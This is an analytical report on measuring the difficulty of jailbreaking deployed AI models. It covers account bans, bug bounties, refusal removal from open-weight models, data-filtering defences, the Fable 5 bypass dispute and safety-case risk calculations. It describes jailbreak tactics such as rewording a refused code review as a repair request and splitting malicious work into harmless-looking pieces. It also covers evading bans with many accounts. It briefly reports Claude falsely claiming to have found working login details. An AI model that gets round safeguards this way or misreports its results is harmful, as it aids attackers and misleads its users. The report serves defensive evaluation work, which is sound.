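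| Secrecy of finds | Winners report their attacks, and the developer can repair the weakness | Attackers can keep, share or sell what they find | Too high for anyone who gets a copy of a working attack |

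## What changes when nobody watches the deployed system?

When a filter blocks a message, the user can open a new chat, reword the message and try again. The filter checks each new version without using the earlier ones, even if 200 have already been blocked. An operator who reviews the logs can link those attempts to one account and restrict it. If one attempt got through, the operator can also study what worked and train the filter to recognise it. If nobody reviews the system, the user can keep trying without being restricted, and any attack that succeeds keeps working.

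### From flags to bans

OpenAI looks for patterns in the use of GPT-5.6 that no single message would reveal. In cybersecurity, these include repeated attempts to combine several software flaws into one attack or to search for flaws on a large scale. In biology and chemistry, they include repeated requests for practical help that its policies forbid. Requests with legitimate uses can also count against an account if they escalate towards something harmful.

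OpenAI can prompt a user to apply for trusted access instead of restricting or banning their account. An honest security researcher can then prove who they are, which an attacker probably won't want to do. OpenAI admits that account enforcement is "a coarse tool", because its automated systems can flag valuable defensive work.

It's unclear how well this works. In describing its enforcement for GPT-5.6, OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it restricted or banned, what share belonged to real attackers, or how long it took to notice them. It has a good reason to keep exact thresholds private, since attackers could stay just below them, but yearly totals would reveal much less. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism research journal from the US military academy at West Point, complains that AI developers in general measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have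 to publish the results.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from games. Ending sessions after repeated flags would have stopped most of the successful attacks in the Gandalf simulation, and after a break-in, Tensor Trust players became harder to beat with similar attacks. So cutting off attackers and repairing defenses can both help a good deal, at least against people playing for fun.

There is little evidence on how quickly companies repair commercial products. OpenAI has a rapid response team for jailbreaks, but it doesn't say how long it took to block the best attack that its automated search found on GPT-5.6. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 took less than a month, since Amazon's bypass, the suspension of the model and the new filter all came in June 2026. Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because no customers were using the model until the repair was finished.

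### What a ban costs an attacker

If a company bans every account that triggers a set number of flags, an attacker needs roughly this many accounts:

accounts needed = flags triggered during the search / flags allowed per account

Suppose an attack triggers 100,000 flags before it succeeds, and the company bans each account after 50 flags. (These numbers are invented.) The attacker needs 2,000 accounts, and if each costs $20 to set up, the accounts alone cost $40,000. If nobody looks at the flags, the attacker needs only one account, which costs $20.

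Bans therefore hinder automated searches the most, because these can need enormous numbers of attempts (one of the UK AI Security Institute's used 660,000 queries). But the company has to ban accounts quickly. Suppose the attacker's program triggers 10,000 flags a day and the ban comes a day after the 50th flag. Each account then lasts for about 10,000 flags, and the attacker needs only ten accounts. Lowering the limit from 50 flags to five would hardly help, because almost all the flags come during the delay. It would also ban more honest users whose work sounds suspicious.

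Bans hardly affect an attack that works on the first try. Someone who gets a reliable jailbreak from a friend may never trigger a flag, so they need only one account whether or not anybody is watching. The same is true of a specialist who develops an attack on a downloaded model and uses it on the commercial product only when the attack is ready. Monitoring can still catch these people later if their project takes weeks and a reviewer notices what they are doing, but by then they may already have some of the answers they wanted.

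### Why challenges can mislead in both directions

Contestants in a jailbreak challenge can usually make failed attempts without losing their accounts. Challenge results therefore apply reasonably well to a product that nobody monitors, but they overstate how easy it is to attack a monitored one.

The organisers of a challenge read the transcripts and fix the weaknesses they find, so the ones contestants used may be gone by the time customers get the system. If nobody monitors the system after that, an attacker who finds a new weakness can keep using it.

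Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and an attacker needs a working one for 90 days. On a system that nobody watches, the attacker spends 30 hours. If an operator notices and blocks each jailbreak after ten days of use, and the next one is just as hard to find, the attacker needs nine jailbreaks and 270 hours. The result of a challenge would be 30 hours for both systems, because a challenge measures only the time to the first success.

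### When an outsider finds the jailbreak

Operators won't notice every attack, particularly one that triggers no flags, so they also depend on outsiders to report what they find. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, argued that AI companies make reporting needlessly hard.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark a reply as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, which doesn't show that the company ignored the problem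 but left him unable to tell whether anyone had fixed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about weapons only from researchers admitted to their bounty programs, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to tell the other companies. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria, even though a successful universal jailbreak embarrasses them.

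Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on Fable 5 avoids most of these problems, although it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this programme because of the government's intervention, and they want a similar one for weapons. The case for secrecy is stronger for weapons, since a published jailbreak could still work on the models of a company that hasn't fixed it. They accept that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful replies, but they object to agreements that also stop researchers from describing their work in general terms after a fix, or from alerting a government.

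Google thinks a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods, given a few examples, can block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their argument, but the UK institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that reporting jailbreaks can't fully solve the problem.

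They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company at once, and publish how often jailbreaks appear in each model and how long each repair takes. These figures would let people compare how well companies watch their systems. University researchers took a small step toward this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the existing center, but companies don't have to respond to the reports.

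### Hosted models and other companies' products

A model can run on a company's servers without anyone at the company reviewing how people use it. Several companies may also host the same model, so a user banned by one could move to another. In July 2026, shortly after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Willison (2026) noted that seven providers already offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at about Moonshot's own price.

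The safeguards can differ between hosts too. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on another company's service, which had none. (He also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning on the unfiltered service, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter.)

The first jailbreak may be just as hard to find when nobody monitors the system, because the model still has its trained refusals and the host may run a good filter. An expert who needs six hours on a monitored service might need about six hours on an unmonitored one with the same filters. The lack of monitoring helps someone running an automated search much more, because they can leave it going for weeks on one account and then use whatever it finds for as long as they like.

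Products built by other companies fall in between. Suppose a business runs a study app on GPT-5.6 for 10,000 students, and one of them repeatedly asks for weapons advice. OpenAI may see only suspicious requests from the business's account. If it bans the account, the other 9,999 students lose the app too.

To avoid this, OpenAI lets businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that it can restrict one end user without affecting the rest. But businesses don't have to use the identifier, and how well it works depends on their sign-up process. If the study app lets anyone create a profile for free, the banned student can return within a minute with a new identifier.

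### Models that anyone can download

Anyone running a downloaded model can switch off its filters, and the developer can't repair or recall the copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside testers pointed this out. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

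The remaining obstacle is the model's trained refusals. *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-drafted newsletter item, describes a study in which a red teamer cut an earlier Moonshot model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its main abilities, in about ten hours and with less than $500 of computing. These second-hand figures are less certain than those from the research papers, but they are consistent with the UK institute's finding that basic techniques are enough.

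Only one person has to retrain an open-weight model to disable its safeguards, because others can use the resulting copy. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. If a copy takes ten hours to make and 1,000 people use it, the average effort is 36 seconds per person.

Before releasing an open-weight model, developers rarely test whether it can be retrained for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

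### How much retraining does it take?

Removing a refusal is easy partly because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. If the model had never learned the subject, an attacker would have to train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used keywords to find documents about hazardous biology, and their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics than an unfiltered model but did as well on unrelated subjects. To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

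They then simulated an attack by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in 10,000 steps. Each step is one small adjustment to the model after it processes a batch of text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

The improvement looks much smaller when measured in money. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

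Casper and colleagues think the training text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. They used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, from a project that cost more than $200,000 including its test questions. An attacker might need expert help and tens of thousands of dollars to assemble something similar, in which case the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. Truly dangerous material could be harder to get. But an attacker could reuse the collection on every new model, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data would be a serious barrier.

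Another weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when given a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard reduced this effect, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model, although a capable model could still explain the passage or help apply it.

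#### A dispute over what the steps measure

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* may have little to do with missing knowledge. Two versions of a model can contain the same information and give the same answers, yet learn at different speeds, because the speed depends on how the model's internal numbers are arranged. An attacker can rearrange them with little effort before retraining. So a model that takes many steps to retrain in its original arrangement may take fewer in another.

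They retrained the *Deep Ignorance* models on biology questions for 293 steps, three times each, with these average results:

| Model | Accuracy on the questions used in retraining | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with its numbers rearranged first | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rearranged model caught up completely on the questions it was trained on. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker rearranges the model. On new questions, which better test whether the model has learned the subject, rearranging closed only about 60% of the gap. The remaining six points could be chance, given so few runs, or a real benefit of filtering. The test also ran for far fewer steps than the original 10,000.

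In their other, more convincing experiment, they rearranged the unfiltered model's weights, which made it slower to retrain than the ordinary filtered model, even though it still had all its hazardous knowledge. Slow retraining is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks such knowledge.

#### Newer attempts

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering (2026)* compares removing individual tokens from the training text with leaving out whole documents and with "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Medical knowledge served as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after whole documents were left out. However, larger models needed less retraining as a proportion of their original training,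 which is discouraging for protecting models hundreds of times as large.

*DETER (2026)* suppressed the unwanted ability during the main training, and restoring it by retraining then took about 1.8 to 3 times as many tokens as it did after filtering. This is a clear gain, but even with three times as many tokens, a $100 computing bill would rise only to $300.

Claims about safeguards added after training need even more caution. Casper and colleagues say that developers often report that these methods resist thousands of retraining examples, but the best result Casper and colleagues know of from independent testers is resistance to several hundred retraining steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks (2026)* also finds such defences brittle. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* cites attacks that undid leading unlearning methods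 with as few as ten examples, none of them about the subject the model was supposed to have forgotten.

### Waiting for an unmonitored model

An attacker who can't break a well-monitored model may be able to wait for an open-weight one that is just as capable. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in its trends report that open models were four to eight months behind. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use a new capability to strengthen their own systems before attackers get it cheaply.

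Kimi K3 shows how capable open-weight models had become by July 2026. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for the best open-weight model of the previous month and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast, a technology news site.

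Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that a joint British and American assessment found that K3's safeguards failed to prevent the model from carrying out offensive cyber operations. A criminal has little reason to spend hours jailbreaking GPT-5.6 and risk losing the account for an attack that K3 can already carry out.

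## What do attacks outside the tests show?

Claude Fable 5 is an unusually good case for comparing safeguard tests with what happened after release. Anthropic published its test results when it launched the model on June 9, 2026. Within days, a well-known hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards, and the US government forced the model offline because of a different bypass.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards keep that ability from people who aren't vetted partners.

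### What the 1,000 hours measured

At launch, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) make this weaker evidence than it sounds.

By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds per attempt. Participants in the earlier bounty on Anthropic's production filters worked at a similar pace.

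Those participants were also attacking an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5. Anthropic had fitted Opus 4.8 with the same classifier and a similar activation probe. A private competition used Fable 5 itself, and no submission succeeded, but there were only 2,000 of them. Participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

By the earlier rule for tests with no successes, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak supports the claim that a crowd like this needs at least about 330 hours on average to find one. The same crowd found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, so Anthropic knew before launch that such jailbreaks existed.

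Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute got further. They needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent, but they couldn't reliably get it through a long task. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

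Whether the institute had found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. FAR.AI's leaderboard counts answers to chat requests, so the institute's first jailbreak might have qualified under that standard. Anthropic's definition requires a jailbreak to unlock most or all cybersecurity tasks, including long ones. Even so, Anthropic expected its classifiers to last only "several days" under continuous attack by top experts.

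Other testers had mixed results on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an attack it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards, and used it to get the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It spent roughly another five days on the UK institute's automated search method and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

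Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and start again after a block. It completed 57% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. That is a big improvement, but some narrow attacks still worked on Fable 5, which Anthropic was about to release.

### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described an attack involving several AI agents and said it had produced useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and the model's supposed hidden instructions.

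Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't written some of these answers, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. The first claim is plausible, because Fable's filters pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and a conversation with Fable can therefore include answers from Opus. The hidden instructions are also weak evidence, because Anthropic publishes its models' instructions and doesn't treat revealing them as a cybersecurity risk.

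The two sides were partly arguing about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny's method coaxes the model to continue despite its refusals and works on nearly all language models. OpenAI would call that a jailbreak. Pliny could therefore have got past Fable's trained refusals without getting past the filters that matter most.

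SecurityWeek doesn't report an independent check of either account. Anthropic says it reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. But a review can miss an attack for the same reason the filters did, especially if the review uses similar software. An outside tester could settle more of the dispute by rerunning Pliny's prompts, confirming which model answered, and comparing the answers with what a search engine returns.

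Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN had 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. He calls 11 a minimum because testing ended early when the model was suspended. By contrast, one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful cybersecurity requests and none worked, and FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks in July produced no universal jailbreak. 0DIN may have had better techniques, or its jailbreaks may have worked on subjects that Anthropic defends less heavily.

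### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

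The exploit code that Anthropic mentions may have been one of these scripts, since a script that tests a repair may have to trigger the flaw.

On June 12, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison's (2026) script recorded the loss of access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m.

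David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's side the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. In remarks quoted by New Kerala (2026), Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call a jailbreak of Mythos minor when it had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation.

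The government may have had other reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

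A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, which is hard to reconcile with that assessment. If that is true, either the Amazon report changed the government's view of the safeguards or different officials disagreed about them.

Anthropic pointed out that other models could find the same flaws. It also objected that requiring every company to recall models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

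*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable was good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the controls would take a valuable tool away from defenders. Their letter is better evidence about the value of such tools than about the bypass, because Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

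Moussouris didn't consider the behaviour a bypass, because repairing code and testing the repair is ordinary defensive work. She predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix it, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was about half right, since the new filter blocks the technique almost every time but, Anthropic admits, also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

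The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the government.

### Why the bypass doesn't contradict the tests

Anthropic gave its testers offensive tasks, such as exploiting flaws and writing ransomware, and mainly wanted to know whether one jailbreak could unlock most of them. Amazon's researchers, by contrast, got the model to do something near the edge of what the filters were meant to block. Anthropic classes repairing simple flaws as a harmless use. It classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, a category the filters often block as a precaution.

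Even a perfect result in the bounty would therefore have been little evidence of how long it takes to find a bypass like Amazon's. Somebody might find one in minutes by rewording a request. Amazon's researchers haven't said how long they took, and Kahn reports that it isn't clear why the company was testing Fable's safeguards.

More people also try to get around the filters after a launch. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spends an hour trying, that is 10,000 hours, ten times the hours spent in the whole bounty. Most of these people will have little skill, but some narrow bypasses require only an ordinary rewording, and together they will try many of these.

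The bypass is still worth taking seriously. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws are. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws described in Amazon's report, which somebody already knew about or had planted. It doesn't show what would have happened with code containing a flaw that only a model as capable as Mythos could find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability to find such flaws, but doesn't report trying it on harder code.

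Anthropic wants Fable 5 to be able to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not flaws that they can't. This is hard for a filter to enforce because, when a user submits a file and asks for repairs, the filter may have to tell which kind of flaw the file contains before anyone has found it.

### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. Anthropic afterwards drafted a severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up the scores on four criteria to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example when there is no quick fix, but not lower it.

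The Amazon bypass would probably score high on "discoverability" (how easily others could obtain it), since it took only a change of wording. But if Anthropic is right that attackers gained nothing over existing tools, the capability score is zero and the jailbreak's overall rating is CJS-0. Sacks would presumably give it a high capability score, because he thought it gave access to Mythos's abilities. They would still have disagreed if they had used the scale, but about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, which they could test by running the same code through other models.

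The time it takes to find a jailbreak affects only the discoverability score. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability while it remains confidential. If somebody posts it online, it gets the maximum score, although neither the safeguards nor the work it took to find it has changed. This makes sense for judging danger, because the next attacker doesn't have to repeat that work.

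A reassuring claim can also be easier to meet when it covers only jailbreaks above a certain severity. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026. If "critical" means the same as in the draft scale, that statement could be true even if testers had found several jailbreaks one level down.

### Attackers who didn't want to be noticed

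Pliny and Amazon's researchers told people what they had done. The best-known case of deliberate misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

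Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were and splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless. Claude sometimes hindered them by claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. Its report doesn't give the figures that a safeguard test would, such as how many hours the attackers spent getting Claude to cooperate or how many approaches failed before one worked. The ten days don't include any time the attackers spent working before anyone noticed.

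The case also can't be compared directly with tests of Fable 5. Anthropic says that even Opus 4.6, released months later, had no filters that blocked cybersecurity requests, so GTG-1002 probably had to get past only trained refusals and whatever monitoring Anthropic had at the time.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on its answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. The companies mostly wanted ordinary answers rather than forbidden ones, so the figures don't measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. But they suggest that a well-funded attacker can get thousands of accounts, which makes banning accounts one at a time a weaker deterrent.

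Attackers may also avoid the safeguards altogether. In April 2026, outsiders used information from a data breach to gain unauthorised access to the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who can access a version with fewer safeguards has less reason to spend hours jailbreaking the public one.

### Only the attacks that somebody caught

These cases are a poor sample of real attacks, because a company's threat report includes only attacks that the company noticed and chose to publish. Attackers who trigger many flags or send requests faster than a human could are more likely to get caught than someone who uses a friend's jailbreak a few times.

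Suppose 100 attackers succeed, 80 quietly and 20 after thousands of blocked attempts. If the company catches 5% of the quiet attacks and half of the noisy ones, it will know of four quiet attacks and ten noisy ones. A reader of its reports would conclude that about 70% of successful attacks take thousands of attempts, when the true figure is 20%.

The company's records can also understate the effort behind an attack. If the company caught a team that had practised on an open-weight model, the records would not include that practice, so the attack would look almost effortless.

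Evidence from attacks outside the tests leaves out attackers who give up, just as the bounty winners' times left out everyone who failed. Bounty organisers can at least count the people who failed, because they know who entered. A company watching ordinary traffic has to work out which blocked messages came from attackers rather than students or security staff, and one attacker may be using many accounts.

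The published cases can't yet show whether the UK institute's six hours or a crowd's 1,000 hours is closer to what a real attacker needs. A company could provide better evidence by randomly sampling the accounts it has restricted for serious misuse and publishing the number of blocked attempts, the time from the first flag to the restriction, and how often the user had already received useful help. This sample would still miss attackers who never triggered a flag. To estimate how many attackers go unflagged, the company could have testers attack the live service from ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who review them, and count how many get caught.

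## Can test results support a claim that a deployed system is safe?

Safeguard tests involve particular testers working for a limited time, but a company that releases a model wants to make a claim about everyone who will use it. It can try to support that claim with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An argument that GPT-5.6 is safe behind OpenAI's filters, with somebody reviewing accounts, therefore wouldn't cover the same model with the filters switched off.

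The simplest safety case is that a model isn't capable enough to help with the harm in question, but developers can rely on this less and less. According to the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four leading companies say their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, so their claims of safety depend on safeguards. In the post's assessment, OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence about the safeguards on their models of the time, though not a complete safety case, and Google DeepMind had published almost nothing.

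To link test results to a claim of safety, evaluators still need a way to decide which measure of a safeguard to use and what value is good enough for a given level of risk, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. For example, AISI's researchers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but that number alone doesn't show whether the model was safe to release.

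### From red-team hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole argument an imaginary developer would make to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm.

A safety case starts by choosing the attackers. In the example they are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The developer also needs a separate argument that the assistant wouldn't give dangerous help to anyone else. This is hard to show for a capable model, given that GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for espionage, appeared to have state backing. RAND (2026), a research institute, says that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, whereas a well-funded group may be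 easier to discourage by raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught. A safety case based on novices provides little evidence that a system is safe from such a group.

Experts then write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a real project, and a red team tries to get them answered. Each answer scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the requests answered against the hours spent. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak would produce a long flat line followed by a steep climb, while one who needs a new trick for every request would produce a slow, steady rise. The time to the first success alone can't distinguish these cases.

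The testers have to be at least as likely to defeat the safeguards as the novices they stand in for. The imaginary developer hires them for their skill, pays large rewards for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. They get at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have, and they can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale online. They can also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker has to make requests in the order the project requires. These choices should make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against a typical novice.

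Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes five hours and a tester would have lost four accounts, the penalty is 20 hours. Testers can't try illegal methods, so experts have to estimate the effect of those.

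A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next daily repair, but a real attacker may be able to use only a few answers a day. The developer in the example therefore repairs the system every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first.

The next step converts delay into risk:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time, r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is how many requests the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time that the safeguards add. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and makes one request a day. This takes 50 days with an unguarded assistant, or 70 days if getting past the safeguards adds 20. An attacker willing to spend 60 days would get all 50 answers from the unguarded assistant but would give up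 on the guarded one before getting them.

The expected harm per year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R for the guarded assistant and for a world without the assistant, and the difference is the added risk. (The printed formula for a world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, evidently by mistake.)

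Subtracting the existing risk could let every company excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to those of other companies. If a poorly guarded rival such as Kimi K3 already gives attackers similar help, the existing risk is high, and a new model adds little to it however weak its safeguards are.

### Ten hours or a hundred

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the conversion works. Suppose 1,000 novices a year try to use a model for a ransomware attack. On average, they are willing to spend 40 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and the share willing to spend at least h hours is e^(−h/40). Each novice who gets past the safeguards becomes one percentage point more likely to succeed in the attack.

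| Hours needed to defeat the safeguards | Attackers who give up | Attackers who get through | Extra successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 221 | 779 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 528 | 472 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 918 | 82 | 0.8 |

If the developer's limit is one extra successful attack per year, a 100-hour safeguard meets it and a 10-hour safeguard doesn't.

But the result depends heavily on a few very persistent people. If the share still willing to continue after h hours is 1/(1 + h/40) instead, 800 attackers remain after ten hours, which is hard to distinguish from 779. After 100 hours, 286 remain instead of 82, and the expected number of extra attacks rises to 2.9, which exceeds the limit even though the safeguard is the same.

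Sharing makes an even bigger difference. Suppose somebody posts a universal jailbreak for the 100-hour system, and other people need only an hour to use it. If the jailbreak works all year, about 975 of the 1,000 attackers get through under the original assumption about persistence, which is more than got past the 10-hour safeguard.

If the operator blocks the jailbreak after a month, about 83 attackers arrive while it works, and 81 of them get through. Another 75 get through during the rest of the year by finding their own jailbreaks. In total, 156 attackers get through, and the expected number of extra attacks is about 1.6. If the operator blocks the original jailbreak after three days, about 89 attackers get through over the year, and the expected number of extra attacks stays just below one. A report that the safeguard takes 100 hours to defeat would be accurate in all these cases.

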